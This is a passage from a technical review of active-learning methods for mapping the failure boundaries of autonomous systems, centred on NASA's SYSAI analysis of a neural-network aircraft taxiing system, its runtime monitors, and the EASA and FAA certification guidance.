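When the same task can succeed on one run and fail on the next, the tester also has to decide which tasks to repeat. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives more repeats to tasks whose success rate is still unclear. On benchmarks for agents, this took 43 to 44 per cent fewer runs than repeating every task equally often. But the method sorts a fixed list of tasks and does not predict results for tasks that lie between them.

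Research on mapping where agents fail is at an early stage. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) cites adaptive methods from rare-event simulation and structural reliability as the strongest precedent for its approach, but notes that none of them had been applied to language-model agents.

### Where the savings shrink

Active learning saves runs in all these fields by skipping tests whose outcome is already clear, so the possible saving depends on how many such tests the alternative would include. If the outcome is in doubt in 60 per cent of the parameter space, random testing already makes 60 per cent of its runs there, so perfect targeting could save at most about 40 per cent of runs. The limit rises to about 95 per cent if the outcome is in doubt in only 5 per cent of the space. These limits are rough, because runs also differ in how much they reveal about nearby parameter values, but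 savings for a system that rarely fails may be much larger than the 20 to 40 per cent on the robot arm once the search has found a failure.

In *AutoODD*'s experiments with few possible inputs, overriding the agent with the Gaussian process's choice worked about as well as overriding it with a random choice. The Gaussian process became more useful as the number of inputs grew.

The failures must also follow a pattern for a surrogate to help, because a failed run gives no information about its neighbours if failures are scattered at random. The *AutoODD* experiments created failures in a digit-reading network by removing images from its training data. The agent did much better when the missing images shared a colour or a digit than when they were chosen at random.

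Active learning also saves little when nearly every run has the same outcome. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* found that it had hardly any advantage over repeating each request equally often on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because the model treated almost all of them alike. In Kim's simulator, seven learned robot controllers failed all 68 test scenarios, so they had no boundary between success and failure to map within those scenarios. The scripted controller succeeded in every one, and one of the seven learned controllers had succeeded in 97.65 per cent of tests in a different simulator. A graded score such as the one Liao and colleagues used could still show under which conditions the gripper came closest to the object, and so where to look for the first success.

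## How designers and certifiers use a boundary map

A designer can use a boundary map to decide what to change in a system or where to forbid its use, and a certifier may accept the map as part of the evidence that the system is safe. Work on a neural network that steers an aircraft down a runway illustrates both uses. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center mapped the network's failures with SYSAI, a tool that combines the dynamic trees, contour rule and shape fitting described earlier. Their papers from 2021, 2022 and 2024 cover the work from the first maps to a design for an onboard monitor.

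### The system and its tests

The system, Autonomous Centerline Tracking, lets an uncrewed aircraft taxi by itself. A camera on the right wing films the runway ahead. For each image, the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how many degrees it points away from the runway's direction. A simple controller with fixed settings turns these two estimates into steering commands for the front wheel, while another controller keeps the speed low and constant. The network has no memory of earlier images.

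An industrial partner supplied the system with its networks already trained. The team tested it in the flight simulator X-Plane, which had also produced the training images. Each run covers the whole taxi down the runway in real time. He and Schumann (2024) report in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* that this takes about three minutes. The performance measure is the largest distance from the centreline, and a run normally fails if this exceeds 40 feet (about 12 metres).

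Moving the 40-foot threshold by 10 feet turns nearly the whole map into failure or success. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) compares three thresholds across varied starting offsets and headings. Almost no runs succeeded at 30 feet, about half did at 40, and all did at 50. A designer should derive the threshold from the widths of the runway and the aircraft, not from the success rate in the tests. The paper points out that too generous a threshold would let the aircraft leave the runway, but it does not explain the choice of 40 feet.

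None of the three papers reports how many runs it took to build a map or checks a map against new runs. The maps can suggest where to look for faults, but their accuracy is unknown.

### What the maps revealed and what a designer can change

The safe starting positions surround the ideal one, which is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, but starts to the left of the centreline succeeded much more often than starts to the right. He, Schumann and Yu suggest examining the training data, the camera's position and the controller. The camera is a likely cause because it is on the right wing, so when the aircraft is too far right, the centreline appears near the edge of the image or outside it. A designer could move the simulated camera to the left wing and repeat the runs. If the pattern reverses, the camera's position is the cause. Until someone fixes the problem, the operator can refuse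 to start the system outside the safe region.

**Gaps in the training data.** He and Schumann plotted where the camera had been when it took the images in one training set. The images came from normal taxi runs that began at different places near the start of the runway, so they included few large offsets further down. An aircraft that joins the runway halfway along would be in a position that few of the training images cover. The designer can add images from such positions or forbid entry there. The gap can be found without running the system, but it does not prove that the system fails there. To find out, the tester would have to make the entry point a parameter and run the system.

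**Time of day.** The network was trained on images taken at 9 a.m. In 2021, He and colleagues reported a high success rate from about 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. and a sharp drop afterwards, when part of the wing cast a shadow on the runway. Success was also lower early in the morning, when the images were darker. The 2024 paper puts the drop after 2 p.m. and does not explain the difference. Its proposed operating hours run until 2.30 p.m., so whichever time is right, they include at least half an hour in which the system performs badly.

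The success rate before the drop is also unclear. The 2022 paper calls it satisfactory, but only about half of the runs in the threshold tests, which were also at 9 a.m., stayed within 40 feet. The time-of-day tests may have used a narrower range of starts, which could explain the difference.

The most direct remedy is to add afternoon images to the training data. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) analysed the failures of a Boeing system that also tracks the centreline, then retrained its network. But retraining can change the network's behaviour under all conditions, so the designer needs a new map afterwards, and runs near the old boundary are a sensible place to start.

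Restricting the hours is quicker, but clock time is a poor substitute for the position of the shadow, which depends on the sun's height and its direction relative to the aircraft. At a given hour, these vary with the date, the latitude and the direction of the runway. On a runway that points the other way, the shadow could cause trouble in the morning instead. A map that uses the sun's position as its parameters would apply to more airports, as would a limit based on that position.

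**Brightness and contrast.** In another experiment, He and colleagues varied the brightness and contrast of the image and always started the aircraft at the same place and heading. Many of the bad settings made the aircraft veer off, mostly to the left and onto the grass. The boundary was curved, so how much contrast the system can lose before it fails depends on the brightness. A designer could train the network on images with these faults or improve the camera's exposure control.

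One of the recorded failures happened because the aircraft had run out of fuel and never moved, which had nothing to do with the camera. Testers need to look at individual failures because a run like this could cause the surrogate to classify harmless camera settings as dangerous. Judged by distance alone, the run would count as perfect, as with the vehicle that never leaves the T-junction. The later rules by He and Schumann therefore include a time limit for reaching the end of the runway.

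To imitate dirt or an insect on the camera lens, the team placed a black square of 10 pixels at different positions in the image. Most positions made little difference, but the network was sensitive to squares near the horizon and near the front wheel, where it probably looks for the centreline. The designer can add a second camera, or black out parts of the training images so that the network learns to manage without them. The published map covers only one size of square, so it does not show what several raindrops would do.

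### Two networks with different weak spots

He and Schumann also compared two trained networks. The first network's position estimates were slightly biased when the aircraft was left of the centreline. The second network's estimates were better there but had large errors far to the right. Steering was still satisfactory with either network, because the controller tolerated their errors. A designer who looked only at those errors might have rejected a network for a fault that seldom makes a run fail.

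With dirt on the lens, the first network performed very well except when the dirt was in a few critical places. The second performed worse overall but was much less sensitive to where the dirt was. The designer could try to train a third network with the strengths of both, or install both and switch between them.

### From a fitted shape to a rule on board

No redesign removes every fault, so the NASA team also uses the maps to set limits for a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks the system while it operates. The design follows ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft with functions that engineers cannot fully verify in advance. Under this standard, the network's output counts as untrusted, and the monitor is conventional software with its own certification. When the monitor detects a violation, a switch replaces the network with a simpler, trusted component. For taxiing, He, Schumann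 and Yu suggest dead reckoning, which estimates the aircraft's position from its speed and direction, or stopping and contacting a remote operator. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a separate demonstration of such a design, also for taxiing with a neural network.

The simplest rule from a map concerns the start. SYSAI fits a shape such as an ellipse to the region of safe offsets and headings, and the monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside it. With invented numbers, the rule might be

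((offset + 1) / 6)² + (heading / 20)² ≤ 1,

where the offset is in metres and positive to the right. The ellipse is centred 1 metre to the left, because starts on the left do better. If the aircraft is 5 metres to the left and points 10 degrees off, the sum is 0.69 and it may start. At 5 metres to the right with the same heading, the sum is 1.25 and it may not. Separate limits on offset and heading that just enclosed the ellipse would allow both starts. (A real ellipse would probably be tilted too, since pointing back towards the centreline helps.)

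A monitor needs a smaller ellipse than the fitted one, because the estimated boundary and the measured position both contain errors. If the boundary could be off by half a metre and the position by 2 metres, the largest permitted distance from the ellipse's centre should fall from 6 metres to 3.5. He and Schumann do not describe such a margin, although they note that the navigation data available to the monitor are unverified.

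Once the aircraft is moving, many of the rules include a time limit so that one bad estimate does not trigger the switch. For example, an aircraft that is too far right must not keep pointing right for more than 10 seconds. The other rules limit its speed to 5 metres per second. At that speed, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees outwards moves 8.7 metres sideways in 10 seconds. To stay within 12 metres of the centreline, it must start the 10 seconds no more than about 3.5 metres off, and even then it has no room to turn back. The designer therefore has to choose the distance and the time limit together.

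The rule for dirt uses the map of sensitive areas directly. He, Schumann and Yu describe these steps:

1. A conventional image-processing program marks the obstructed parts of the image.
2. The monitor compares their positions with the map.
3. It adds up the obstructions, weighted by the risk at each position, and compares the total with a limit.
4. It checks that the obstruction persists and has no other explanation, such as darkness.
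5. It combines the result with those of the other rules and sets the switch.

Without the map, the monitor would have to react to every spot above a certain size and would often shut down the network unnecessarily. The 2024 rules for brightness and fuzziness lose this advantage because they set a separate limit for each, although the 2021 map showed a curved boundary.

### Switching between networks

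F3269 provides for switching from the untrusted component to a trusted one. He and Schumann add an intermediate step, in which the monitor first looks for another network that suits the conditions. Their rules give priority to the first network when the aircraft is well to the right and to the second when it is on the left. If dirt appears where it would disturb the first network, the monitor switches to the second.

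The rules conflict when the aircraft is well to the right and has dirt in a critical place, because the position rule selects the first network and the dirt rule selects the second. To show which network is better in that situation, a map would have to vary position and dirt together. The monitor also relies on the active network's estimate of the aircraft's offset. The second network makes its largest errors far to the right, where the monitor should replace it, and if it underestimates the offset there, the switch may come too late.

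Engineers can verify that the monitor applies its rules correctly, but the limits in those rules come from estimated maps. He and Schumann therefore go too far when they write that the monitor assures that the newly selected network performs safely. The two networks may also share a weakness, for example if neither was trained on afternoon shadows. The trusted fallback is still necessary for such cases.

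Switching between the two networks can suddenly change the steering if their estimates differ. The proposed switch can therefore phase one network out gradually, and another rule limits how often it may switch back and forth. He and Schumann list the harmful effects of switching as a subject for future work.

### Whether any of this improves safety

The three papers illustrate what a designer can do with the maps. None compares failure rates before and after a design change, or with and without the monitor, so they do not show whether the aircraft becomes safer. He, Schumann and Yu call their process a draft.

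Comparing the system with and without the monitor would be feasible. If the system fails in 10 per cent of randomly chosen conditions and the monitor halves that rate, about 430 runs with the monitor and 430 without it would have an 80 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level. At three minutes per run, they would take 43 hours. The comparison should also count the monitor's unnecessary stops.

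### What European certifiers ask for

Established standards for aircraft software, such as DO-178C, assume that engineers can trace a program's behaviour to written requirements. That is not possible for a network whose behaviour comes from training data. In 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, with a list of objectives that a developer should meet. He and Schumann select 19 of these and write that SYSAI can address most of them. They connect the monitor's rules to two objectives on risk mitigation, but do not go through the rest one by one. A boundary map helps with some much more than with others:

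| Objective | What the developer should do | What a boundary map adds |
|---|---|---|
| SA-01 | Define measures of performance and reliability | Success rates under different conditions, for a stated threshold |
| DM-03 | Identify the operating conditions that guide the choice of data | Evidence of which conditions matter, such as time of day |
| DM-04 | Ensure that the data have correct labels | Very little |
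| LM-04 | Give quantified guarantees for new data | Little without a separate random sample |
| LM-07 | Estimate bias and variance, and show that training is reproducible | Little, unless the tester maps several retrained networks |
| SRM-01, SRM-02 | Decide whether extra risk mitigation is necessary, and provide it | Limits for a runtime monitor |

The 2021 guidance was also a poor match for this system because it covered only "Level 1" AI, which assists a person. EASA has its own scale for these levels, although He and Schumann explain Level 1 using a scale for driving automation in cars. On EASA's scale, Level 2 systems make decisions or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention (EASA, 2026). A network that steers an uncrewed aircraft fits Level 2 or Level 3 better than Level 1.

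EASA extended its guidance to Level 2 in March 2024 with *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. In June 2026 it proposed a third issue, which adds Level 3 and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. EASA published its first proposal for binding rules in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet responded to the public comments in September 2026, and a second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

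*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that current guidance requires developers to provide evidence that there are no safety gaps anywhere in the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions for which they designed the system. EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into boxes and examining each one. For the taxiing system, dividing each of seven parameters (offset, heading, time of day, brightness, contrast and the two coordinates of a dirt spot) into five bins makes 78,125 boxes, and one three-minute run in each box would take 163 days.

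Active learning leaves most of these boxes empty, so its map can reveal a safety gap but not rule one out. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) distinguishes completeness, meaning the data cover the combinations of conditions, from representativeness, meaning they follow the prescribed distribution. Runs chosen by active learning provide neither, and the fresh random sample described earlier can provide only representativeness. According to the paper, no published process yet satisfies both requirements.

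*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not prescribe particular tools. A developer is therefore free to submit a boundary map. The map would help answer several questions that EASA's conference paper recommends authorities ask, such as where the limits of the intended operating conditions are and whether the tests include abnormal conditions. The same paper advises qualifying an AI-based tool if people rely on its output for safety without checking it independently. SYSAI would probably need qualification if its map alone served as evidence. The case for qualifying it is weaker if the developer uses the map only to choose tests and independent runs supply the evidence.

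EASA's work also supports using monitors. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a non-binding report by EASA and the company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write that performance guarantees require the inputs in service to match the distribution identified during development. The SYSAI rules only partly check for this match, because they cover only conditions that someone thought to vary or measure. A freshly painted line leading off to a taxiway could confuse the network without violating any limit on brightness, fuzziness or dirt.

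### What American certifiers ask for

In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) requires evidence that AI is safe before anyone uses it in aviation. The agency also states on its website that traditional design assurance is not enough for systems based on machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint American and European industry standard for developing such systems, ARP6983/ED-324, which should provide more detailed guidance. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026. In the meantime, developers have to agree an approach with the FAA case by case, as the makers of the runway detector described earlier were doing.

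The FAA's roadmap also distinguishes between learned AI, which stays fixed in service, and learning AI, which continues to adapt, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reports in *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The taxiing network is learned AI, so its map applies until someone retrains the network or changes another part of the system. NASA's adaptive flight controller keeps learning in flight, so a map of its behaviour after one flight could be out of date by the end of the next. Its tests therefore have to include the learning process, as He's simulations of the damaged aircraft did.
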